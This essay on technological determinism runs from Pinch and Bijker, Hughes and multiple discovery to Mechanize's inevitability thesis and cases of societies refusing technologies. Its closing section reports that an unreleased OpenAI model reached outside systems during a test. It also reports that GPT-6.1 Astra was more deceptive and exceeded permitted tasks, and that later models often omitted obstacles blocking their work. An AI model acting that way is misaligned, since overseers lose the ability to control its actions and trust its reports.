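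Archaeologists sharply criticised how Lemonnier interpreted his maps, and Lemonnier (2012) returned to the maps in *Pourquoi les maisons ?* to reconsider explanations based on style and identity. A map can show that two groups build different houses without showing why, since each group may only be doing what its grandparents did. The fences are better evidence because Lemonnier also knew who built them and what the builders thought of them.

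Leroi-Gourhan would have accepted most of this variation, since he never expected the details of a tool to be predictable. Although the Baruya did not adopt their neighbours' fences, they adopted some other foreign techniques quickly. They traded for steel axes before they had met any Europeans, and gave up stone ones because steel cut down trees much faster. The adoption claim is more accurate when the advantage is large, which is also one of Dafoe's conditions.

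Bryan Pfaffenberger, an American anthropologist, rejected what he called the "standard view" of scholars who would say that the axe shows the technical core of a culture and the fence only its decoration. Gosselain (2011) discusses evidence against this view from ancient Andean metalwork. Smiths there often mixed gold into a copper alloy and then removed copper from the surface until the object looked golden, although they could have put a thin layer of gold on the outside instead. Heather Lechtman, who studied the method, thought the smiths believed that an object's appearance should come from what was inside it. The alloy was also tougher than pure gold, so belief may not have been their only reason, but it affected the chemistry of the process as well as the ornament.

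Pfaffenberger argued that the neutral-tool view and the autonomy view make the same mistake, because both hide the social relations in technology. His study of irrigation in Sri Lanka illustrates this. From the 1930s the government moved poor families to new settlements and gave each an equal plot beside a canal. Farmers near the head of the canal took too much water, those at the far end lost crops, and some families became rich while others lost control of their land. Someone who holds the neutral-tool view would blame greedy farmers for misusing a sound canal, while someone who holds the autonomy view would blame canals themselves, because water reaches some fields first. Water also reached some fields first in many older villages, but each family there had land in different parts of the field, and in a drought the villagers shared out the part nearest the reservoir. The planners built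 the new canals without these arrangements, an omission that neither view would lead anyone to notice.

### How technology came to look like a separate thing

If people believe in autonomy only because they overlook social relations, it is odd that so many began to believe in it at around the same time. The British anthropologist Tim Ingold offers a historical explanation in *The perception of the environment*. A basket-maker's technique is what she can do with her hands and eyes. She learned it from particular people and uses it among relatives and neighbours. Ingold argues that societies like hers have tools and skills but no technology, if "technology" means a body of rational principles that exists apart from the people who apply them.

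In Ingold's account, such a separate sphere arose as employers and engineers detached skilled work from the worker. Engineers built the rules of a job into a machine, and the owner paid someone a wage to tend it. This moved the skilled person from the centre of production to its edge, a change he considers more important than any increase in the machine's complexity. People could then see technology as having its own laws and acting on society.

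Ingold therefore disagrees with Gehlen, who saw no such break in history. Ingold is closer to Ellul in thinking that something changed, but he locates the change in how people work, which employers and unions can alter. The detachment also had earlier beginnings and was never complete. Roman potters in southern Gaul fired tens of thousands of vessels at a time for buyers they would never meet, and the automated machine tools that Noble studied still needed skilled operators.

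Believing that technology is autonomous can also help make it so. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, argues that apparent technological imperatives are political achievements. But if citizens and officials think their only task is to adapt to new technology, nobody steers it, and it does come to govern them. His example is the word "agribusiness", which its promoters used in the mid-twentieth century to make large industrial farms seem inevitable. Farm policy came to favour these farms, and people who want smaller ones now have to oppose the subsidies as well as the idea that large farms are inevitable. Dotson reads Ellul and Winner as describing this failure to steer technology, which makes them less deterministic than constructivists often suggest.

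### Winner's objection

Winner answered the constructivists in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He accepted that their studies showed people had choices, but complained that they explained where technologies came from and then lost interest in what those technologies did to people. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant. A researcher who follows the participants in a dispute will miss people who had no voice in it and possibilities that nobody powerful allowed onto the agenda.

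The air tyre shows how serious these omissions can be. In the 1890s bicycle tyres helped cause a worldwide rubber boom. Agents of King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled the Congo as his private possession, forced villagers to collect wild rubber, took their families hostage and killed many who did not bring enough. These villagers had no part in the debates about vibration and speed, so they do not appear in Pinch and Bijker's account, although the tyre affected them far more than it affected any cyclist. Pinch and Bijker planned a further stage of research to connect machines with wider politics, but admitted they had not yet carried it out.

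Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) makes a related criticism from within the field, that the original method assumes the groups are roughly equal and all present while the design is still open. The recumbent's supporters were present but had much less power than the body that wrote the rules.

Aibar replies that constructivists know groups are unequal and that closure is seldom democratic. He thinks weaker groups usually understand their own interests and need resources more than a philosopher's moral advice. The Congolese villagers did not need to be told that forced labour was wrong, but they could not get help from abroad until somebody noticed them. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, saw that ships brought rubber to Antwerp and went back carrying mostly soldiers, guns and ammunition. He started a campaign that helped to end Leopold's personal rule in 1908.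 Morel was studying consequences, which is what Winner wanted scholars of technology to do.

### Choice up close, necessity from a distance

The American historian Thomas Misa noticed in the late 1980s that scholars' conclusions depended on the scale of their studies. Scholars who looked closely at one workshop or invention usually found people making choices, while those who surveyed whole economies over a century or more usually found technology pushing everyone in the same direction. For example, a study of the bicycle from 1879 to 1898 would find quarrels and failed products, but a comparison of 1800 with 1950 would find that nearly every industrial country ended up with much the same bicycle.

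Dafoe's argument about competition explains part of this difference, but some of it may come from how scholars choose their evidence. Constructivists like to study controversies, which necessarily involve alternatives. A survey of a century tends to leave out designs that disappeared, so the survivors look inevitable. Misa recommended studying the firms, banks, professional associations and standards bodies that connect individual decisions to the larger pattern. The cycling body that excluded the recumbent is one example.

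### Momentum at BASF and IG Farben

Thomas Hughes, another American historian, thought that people can easily shape a technical system while it is young, but that the system gains momentum as it grows. By momentum he meant resistance to change, which builds up as owners invest capital, workers and engineers acquire special skills, and organisations come to depend on the system. He did not think even the largest systems became autonomous.

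Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 article on hydrogenation, which means combining hydrogen with other substances, here at high pressure. In 1913 the German chemical company BASF began making ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at Oppau. When the First World War cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives and fertiliser, the government helped to pay for a much larger plant at Leuna. After the war BASF looked for other products it could make with its compressors and pressure vessels and the chemists and engineers who knew how to use them. In 1923 it began producing methanol in a similar way. BASF joined other firms to form IG Farben in 1925, and two years later Leuna was making petrol from brown coal.

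IG Farben had expected oil to become scarce. Instead, drillers found large new fields, the Depression reduced demand, and synthetic petrol cost several times as much as imported petrol before duty. The company considered abandoning synthetic petrol but continued. In December 1933 it signed a contract with Hitler's government. The government guaranteed a price that would cover costs and provide a profit, and IG Farben agreed to more than triple output at its Leuna plant. Hughes argued that the company's commitment to hydrogenation helped to draw it into this alliance.

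The case resembles Winner's account of NASA looking for a new mission. The engineers had a powerful means and looked for ends it could serve, which gives the adaptation claim some support. But momentum explains the company's willingness to expand better than it explains the expansion itself. IG Farben could not have tripled a loss-making business without a buyer, and the government wanted fuel that an enemy's navy could not cut off.

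In Britain, Imperial Chemical Industries had built a large ammonia plant at Billingham, and when fertiliser sales fell it also turned to making petrol from coal. The government gave this petrol a tax advantage over imports, and the new plant opened in 1935. So similar equipment and skills led managers in a democracy to make a similar request. But the British government offered much less support than the German one, and Britain never built a synthetic fuel industry on the German scale.

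The idea of momentum, like the adoption claim, needs a measure that does not depend on the outcome, such as the capital, jobs and skills tied up in a system before anyone tries to change it.

### What can redirect a mature system

Aibar denies that democratic control has one right moment, because people can reopen a settled design with enough work. Cyclists did this in California in the 1970s, when they fitted old frames with fat tyres and rode them down mountain tracks. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* applies Pinch and Bijker's method to what followed. But a few enthusiasts can't build a new kind of electricity grid without anyone else's help or permission, as they could a new kind of bicycle.

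Hughes thought that changing the direction of a large system usually took a combination of outside events, disaster and a change of values. The Netherlands had all of these in the 1970s. Dutch cities had been making room for cars by widening roads and demolishing houses. In 1971 about 3,300 people died in traffic, more than 400 of them children, and parents formed a movement called Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder"). In late 1973 an oil embargo led the government to ban Sunday driving for a time, so people saw their streets without cars. Over the following decades, governments built cycle tracks and slowed traffic in residential areas. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, though they still travel most of their distance by car. They had an advantage over most countries because many of them had never stopped cycling.

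Protest is often too weak by itself to change an established industry. In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, Hess (2015) argues that movements trying to replace fossil fuels face companies with much more money and political influence. These movements do better in coalitions with groups that have power of their own, such as trade unions, small businesses and technology firms. Hess also wants movements to develop alternative designs, so that cities and power companies have something to switch to.

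Even with public support, such changes are slow and expensive. In the early 1970s Utrecht drained part of its medieval moat and built a motorway there. Residents voted in 2002 for a plan that included restoring the moat, and the city finished refilling it in 2020.

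## Whether the same inventions would have come anyway

Dutch parents and voters changed how their cities used the car, but only decades after engineers had built it. According to the development claim, nobody had much choice at that earlier stage. The main support for this claim is multiple invention, in which different people independently invent the same thing. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, infers from such cases that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

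### Lists of inventions made more than once

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, drawn from histories of mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded, as Kroeber had in 1917, that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any one inventor.

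Ogburn and Thomas admitted that the entries in their list were uneven. The list credits both Kant and Laplace with explaining how the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, though Laplace's account was much more scientific. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's and William Harvey's contributions differed so widely. But they kept the principle of hydrostatics, crediting it to Archimedes and to Simon Stevin, who lived eighteen centuries later and had studied Archimedes.

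A more general problem is that a broad label can make different inventions look like the same one. The list has four entries under "telegraph", all from the 1830s, including Samuel Morse's and that of William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone. Cooke and Wheatstone's early telegraph had five needles that pointed to letters on a board, whereas Morse's marked a code on a strip of paper. These are the same invention if we count telegraphs, but different inventions if we count ways of spelling out a message. Leroi-Gourhan had the same difficulty with the spear-thrower. Some inventions, however, were made more than once even under a narrow label. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both made aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it.

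In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person or group. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle, so a discovery made only once needs explaining, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. One explanation is that researchers drop a project when they learn that somebody else has finished it, which certainly happens. But if every discovery made once counts as one that others were about to make, no discovery could refute the hypothesis.

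Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) says that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed.

### How many ideas nobody finds

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used an orchard to explain how chance could produce many multiples. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, some apples will have several hands on them and others none. When each apple has m pickers on average, the share with exactly k pickers is close to mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!, the Poisson distribution. Here m = 1, so about 37 per cent of the apples have no picker, 37 per cent have one and 26 per cent have two or more.

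If the apples are ideas within reach and the pickers are independent researchers, the researchers find 63 per cent of the ideas. They find about 42 per cent of those (26/63) more than once. Although they miss more than a third of the ideas within reach, a historian who saw only the discoveries would find that multiples were very common and might conclude that discovery was inevitable.

| Average number of independent finders per idea | Ideas that nobody finds | Share of found ideas with two or more finders |
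|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

An idea that everyone misses may still turn up later. In the model, three rounds of searching, each with an average of one finder per idea, would leave 5 per cent of ideas undiscovered, provided people keep looking and the ideas remain possible to find. The number of people looking matters too, since cutting the average number of finders per idea from three to one raises the share of missed ideas from 5 to 37 per cent. Merton warned that funders who support only one team, to avoid wasteful duplication, may prevent a discovery that would otherwise have been very likely. He also argued that second discoverers are not superfluous, since scientists sometimes overlook a finding the first time, as they did Mendel's.

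Merton's cases fit the model only in part. Of his 264 multiples, 179 had two finders and 51 had three, while the model with m = 1 predicts 184 and 61. But eleven had six or more finders, and the model predicts fewer than one. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same surplus of discoveries with many finders in Merton's data, in a larger historical collection of 1,434 multiples and in records of protein structures.

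Li and colleagues also searched some 40 million journal articles using the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite an article without citing the work it built on. They selected 12,564 influential articles with high scores and counted as multiples those that had displaced the same earlier paper. They again found crowding. They reject Merton's mathematics but conclude that he was right about inevitability.

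That conclusion doesn't follow. We would expect crowding if a few ideas attract many researchers and most attract hardly any, and in that case people may never find many of the neglected ones. Two papers can also displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), one missing citation can move a paper from the lowest score on the index to the highest, and the index can miss a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other.

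### Papers, proteins and patents

Famous cases are a poor guide to how common multiples are, because historians collect them for being multiples. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that start from a whole field instead. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5 per cent of projects would be beaten by the time they finished. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, which let two economists, Hill and Stein, see which teams had been doing the same work. They found more than one team working on 2.9 per cent of proteins.

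The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so officials had to decide between rival claimants. Clancy compares 1,329 such decisions with 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of about 0.02 per cent. This is probably too low, since inventors who know they have lost may never apply. INSEAD Knowledge points out that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention.

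Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody does in twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. For an important idea, the yearly chance might be 10 per cent, which lowers the chance that it stays unpublished to 12 per cent. Some evidence supports this difference between important ideas and others. Papers on proteins that several teams had worked on received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

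So the development claim is probably more accurate for inventions that many people can see will be valuable, such as the telephone in the 1870s. It is least accurate for ideas whose importance nobody expects, such as the number theory that later became the basis of codes.

Wars provide another test, because they separate scientists who previously read each other's work. After the First World War began, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' papers became less alike each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might be able to help. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

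### Who knew what

Every count of multiple discoveries depends on the discoverers having worked independently, which is hard to establish. Li and colleagues describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. But the two pairs were not entirely independent, because Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs and Crick had read a report of Franklin's measurements.

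AI could make the problem harder. Suppose a company announces that thousands of its AI agents have proved a famous conjecture within days. A mathematician objects that the company adopted the method after hearing of her unpublished work, parts of which she had typed into its AI tools. The company replies that nobody there saw her work and that its model learned nothing from her prompts.

Even if both replies are true, a rumour that a certain method looks promising could be enough to make the company point its agents at it, without anyone there seeing any of the proof. Even a rumour that rivals think a problem is within reach can help a company decide where to spend its money. An outsider would need to know who at the company heard what, and when the company chose the problem and the method.

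Records of conversations cannot remove another difficulty, which is that AI models from different companies are trained on much the same literature. They may therefore suggest the same approaches and leave out the same alternatives. If mathematicians rely on such models, multiples could become more common even if the share of possible discoveries that somebody makes does not increase.

### Two hemispheres

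Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that societies do not choose their technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas and Eurasia had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated fields, cities with street grids, dyed cotton cloth, currency, a concept of zero, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

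Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, draws counterexamples from the same societies. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but had no carts. The Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but still carried everything on foot. Some historians attribute the absence of carts to a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded llamas but never harnessed them to a cart.

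The wheelbarrow may not have been an obvious alternative, since Eurasians had used carts for more than three thousand years before the first known wheelbarrows appeared in China. This makes it less likely that the Aztecs considered wheelbarrows and rejected them. But it also weakens Mechanize's argument, because the parts of a very useful invention were available for millennia before anyone combined them.

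The order of invention differed as well. Eurasians used carts for about three thousand years before they had a zero, while Mesoamericans had a zero but never used carts. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans came, although by then iron tools had been common in the Near East for more than two thousand years.

Both sides can cite the case because they describe it at different levels of detail. Intensive farming and states with taxes appeared in both hemispheres, but ploughs, carts and iron swords appeared in only one, and these made a great deal of difference when the two met. The choice of societies also matters, because people usually call a society a civilisation if it has cities, rulers and monuments, so it is not surprising that civilisations share these. Aboriginal Australians lived largely apart from Eurasia for even longer than the Aztecs' ancestors did, and they had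 neither metalworking nor writing when the British arrived.

### Coming, and coming in a particular way

Mechanize's essay applies its view of history to AI, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people choose now. It predicts that tools that help workers will give way to AI that replaces them, because robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms at once without a thousand cleaners. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may delay this, but they think the only real choice is between hastening it and waiting for others to do it.

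They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed by about 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They take this as evidence that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. But one quick success doesn't show that inventions usually arrive quickly, or how many possible inventions nobody has made. Drago adds that people chose to bring modern AI forward. Google published the research behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return.

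Drago's other example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with coal. He thinks developers could similarly favour AI that makes workers more capable, though he admits it is uncertain whether such AI would stay competitive. His strongest objection is that Mechanize can explain away any exception. They can say that a technology offered no decisive advantage whether it fails to appear or people bring it forward.

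Ilija Lichkovski replies that a few people and moments have an outsized influence on history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. This is a good argument against fatalism in general, but Petrov affected the use of missiles, not their invention. Lichkovski's example of movable type is more relevant, because the same basic invention appeared twice with very different consequences. Chinese printers had it four centuries before Gutenberg, but it had less effect there, partly because they needed thousands of characters.

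The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. A civilisation that acted together well could choose among technologies. This is a fair reply to a claim about all of history, but the improvement may come too slowly to affect AI.

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if we separate whether a technology will come from when it will come, what form it will take and who will control it. In the early 1990s, for example, some system for reading documents over computer networks was almost certainly coming. France's state telephone company had run one, Minitel, since 1982. The University of Minnesota had Gopher, which was at first more popular than the World Wide Web. In 1993 Minnesota announced that it would charge some users a licence fee for Gopher, and the physics laboratory CERN soon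 gave the Web's software away. Today anyone can put up a website without asking the Web's inventors, which the state of computing in 1993 did not guarantee.

Control matters even more if Mechanize is right about automation. Drago quotes an earlier estimate by Barnett of a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. Mechanize expects people to live on investments, government payments and charity instead. Whether they can will depend on who owns the machines and who can tax the owners, and we can't infer either from the claim that the machines are inevitable.

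### "Someone else would do it"

People sometimes conclude that if an invention was inevitable, its inventor is not responsible for it. In August 1945, ten German scientists held by the Allies at Farm Hall, an English country house, heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. One of them, Otto Hahn, had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann in 1938 and felt partly to blame. Heisenberg, who was also there, later described discussing Hahn's responsibility with the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. They reasoned that if Hahn had not discovered fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later.

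If Hahn had not discovered fission, someone else plausibly would have within a few years, since several laboratories were doing similar experiments. But a few years would have mattered a great deal. If physicists had learned of fission in 1941, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945. Hahn has a better excuse because he was trying to identify the products of a nuclear reaction and could not have foreseen Hiroshima, but an engineer who knows what a product is for cannot use that excuse.

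Being replaceable reduces the difference one person makes. Suppose an engineer refuses to work on a product that will injure 1,000 people a year, and the employer needs three months to find somebody else. The refusal prevents only about 250 injuries. If the employer had a replacement waiting, the refusal might prevent none. But people can be responsible for a harm that would have happened without them. If two people separately put a fatal dose of poison in a man's tea, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, but no court would acquit them both for that reason.

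People can also help make the excuse true by acting on it. If ten engineers can build something dangerous, and each goes ahead because the other nine would, the prediction is correct only because all ten act on it, and they could make it false by agreeing not to build it.

Barnett and colleagues think full automation will bring medical cures and great wealth, and that people should be glad of it. Their case for hastening it rests on that judgment, because inevitability alone would be just as good a reason to wait. They do not ask to be excused, but Drago thinks that belief in a fixed future lets people avoid blame, which is why he named the belief after Calvin's doctrine of predestination. He also notes that Mechanize is recruiting. Its essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, which makes sense only if the people who take them will affect at least when automation comes.

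## Whether a society can refuse a technology that works

The adoption claim is that people will use a machine if it gives them an advantage. This would not follow even if engineers were bound to build the machine sooner or later. A fair test of the claim needs a strict standard for what counts as refusal, because people leave most inventions unused for ordinary reasons.

A refusal counts against the claim if the technique was feasible and offered an advantage, and the people who declined it knew this and kept refusing it. The refusal should last at least a generation, so that the people who made the decision have retired and their successors have had a chance to reverse it. The nuclear-powered bomber does not meet the feasibility condition. The United States worked on one for about fifteen years before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, and never flew an aircraft on nuclear power.

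Societies have also resisted technologies in different ways. Japan only delayed heart transplants, Dutch cities redirected the car instead of giving it up, and governments prohibited leaded petrol for ordinary cars. Only a lasting prohibition contradicts the adoption claim outright, but redirection challenges Ellul's view that nobody could accept a technique while refusing some of its uses.

### Guns in Japan, telephones among the Amish

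Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. Yet guns lost most of their military importance under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese returned to the sword, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman from a distance.

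Historians have since found a good deal wrong with this story. The shoguns licensed gunsmiths and restricted who could own guns, but they never abolished guns. Castles kept stocks of muskets, and farmers used guns to drive wild boar off their crops. In some domains the farmers had more guns than the samurai. After the government put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, so its rulers had little to gain from better guns. Japan therefore fails the test on advantage for most of the period. When it faced rivals again, after American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords rushed to buy and build modern weapons.

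The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, are a better case. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, has its own rules, and its members consider how a new device would affect family and congregation. Around 1910, church leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from the home. Later they let neighbours share one in a shed outside. Members may ride in a car but not own one, and many districts allow a tractor engine to power machinery at the barn but not to pull a plough. The Amish choose how to use these machines even though they can see every day what their non-Amish neighbours gain from them.

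The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to more than 400,000 now, because they have large families and most of their children join the church. A group that declined the car has grown much faster than the people who adopted it, which is the opposite of what a simple argument from competition predicts. But the Amish do not have to defend themselves. They live under the protection of the American armed forces, and they hire drivers and use hospitals when they need to. A small community inside a powerful state can refuse a great deal, but the state itself may have less freedom to do so.

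### A reactor that never ran

In November 1978, Austrians voted against opening a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, that was ready to switch on. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and some people voted no mainly to embarrass the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The electricity companies later built a station nearby that burned coal and gas.

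Austria is the hardest case here for Ellul to explain. He would have expected the country to suffer eventually for its refusal, but nearly half a century later it is richer per head than France, which gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors. He could say that Austria never gave up efficient electricity, since its rivers supply more than half of what it uses and it imports some power from neighbours with reactors. That made refusing easier, but voters still refused, and they did so after the companies had already paid for the plant.

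Other countries' records on nuclear power are harder to interpret. American companies stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s largely because construction costs had risen and demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, which is too recent to show whether its refusal will last. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase out nuclear power, then repealed it in 2025 amid worries about energy supplies. Anyone who cited Belgium as a lasting refusal in 2020 would have been wrong, even though the law stood for almost a generation.

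### Research on genes and weapons made from germs

In 1974, molecular biologists paused some of their DNA research and asked colleagues to do the same until a conference could assess the risks. They never intended to refuse the research altogether. At Asilomar in California in February 1975, they replaced the pause with safety rules, which required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous and, for some work, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and American doctors could prescribe it from 1982. Scientists kept to the pause without inspectors, probably because few laboratories could do the work and their members knew one another. Winner reports a warning at meetings on the subject that high school students might soon be able to do such experiments, in which case a promise among colleagues would no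 longer be enough.

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Trials in the Pacific had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas, so the weapons looked feasible. But Nixon already had nuclear weapons, and his advisers saw that germs could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. A 1972 treaty banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

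The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had ended their own programme. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. Inspections might therefore have let the United States prove its compliance, as well as exposing Soviet violations.

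The United States has refused biological weapons for more than fifty years, and for about twenty of those years its main rival was cheating on the ban. This shows that a great power can hold back alone if it has another way to deter attack. It is weaker evidence against the adoption claim, because biological weapons offered little to a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit, has met wider resistance. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A survey published in 2020 found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly permitted it.

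So far, though, the ban has required people to give up very little. Editing can alter the wrong piece of DNA, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen several embryos and choose one without it. The real test of the ban will come if somebody shows that editing can safely give children an advantage that screening cannot. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised 30 million dollars to study whether editing could be made safe.

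### What lists of restraint leave out

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned after development or never built, though he says many still need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) notes that people at the time often thought these technologies were inevitable. In one case, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

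Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, gives a similar list of technologies that were held back in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). It includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American rules blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. This was a delay, not a permanent refusal, but such cases undermine the idea that a useful technology is always adopted quickly.

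Maas and Grace searched for cases of restraint, so their lists show that it happens but not how often. 160 refusals would be 16 per cent of the total if people have faced a thousand tempting technologies, but 0.16 per cent if they have faced a hundred thousand. Maas thinks the lists are more likely to be too short than too long, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few records, and people later assume it would never have worked. He may be right, but some entries are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol ones, but batteries of the time gave a short range, and buyers may have preferred petrol cars because they were better.

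Nuclear weapons are more informative because we know roughly how many countries started or considered a programme. Maas counts between 31 and 38 such programmes. Ten countries went on to build a bomb, so roughly 70 per cent of the programmes ended without one. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many of the governments that stopped, such as those of South Korea and Taiwan, were under American pressure. Restraint was also easier for them because American protection deterred their enemies and international inspectors could check whether their neighbours were diverting nuclear material to weapons.

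### The AI companies slow down

In 1977 Winner wrote that any suggestion of a slowdown, limitation or moratorium on scientific research was "unthinkable at present". He quoted Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had concluded thirty years earlier that if scientists like him suppressed their work, the field would pass to the most irresponsible engineers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as replying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

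OpenAI has tried slowing down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it said it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this only days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. So rivalry did not prevent a pause, but the pause was brief. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September,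 27 days after the first announcement.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The company held back only this larger model. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that the cheaper model, Sol, received its 6.1 upgrade at the company's developer conference.

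OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it scrapped version 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had also resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says Astra is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development.

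OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but this does not meet the standard for refusal, because customers can buy a newer model that does the same jobs and OpenAI never said it wanted to do without such models. By that standard, OpenAI delayed Astra and redirected some of the work.

### Limits that rivals could check

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to refusal by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as one measure, an idea OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward earlier that month.

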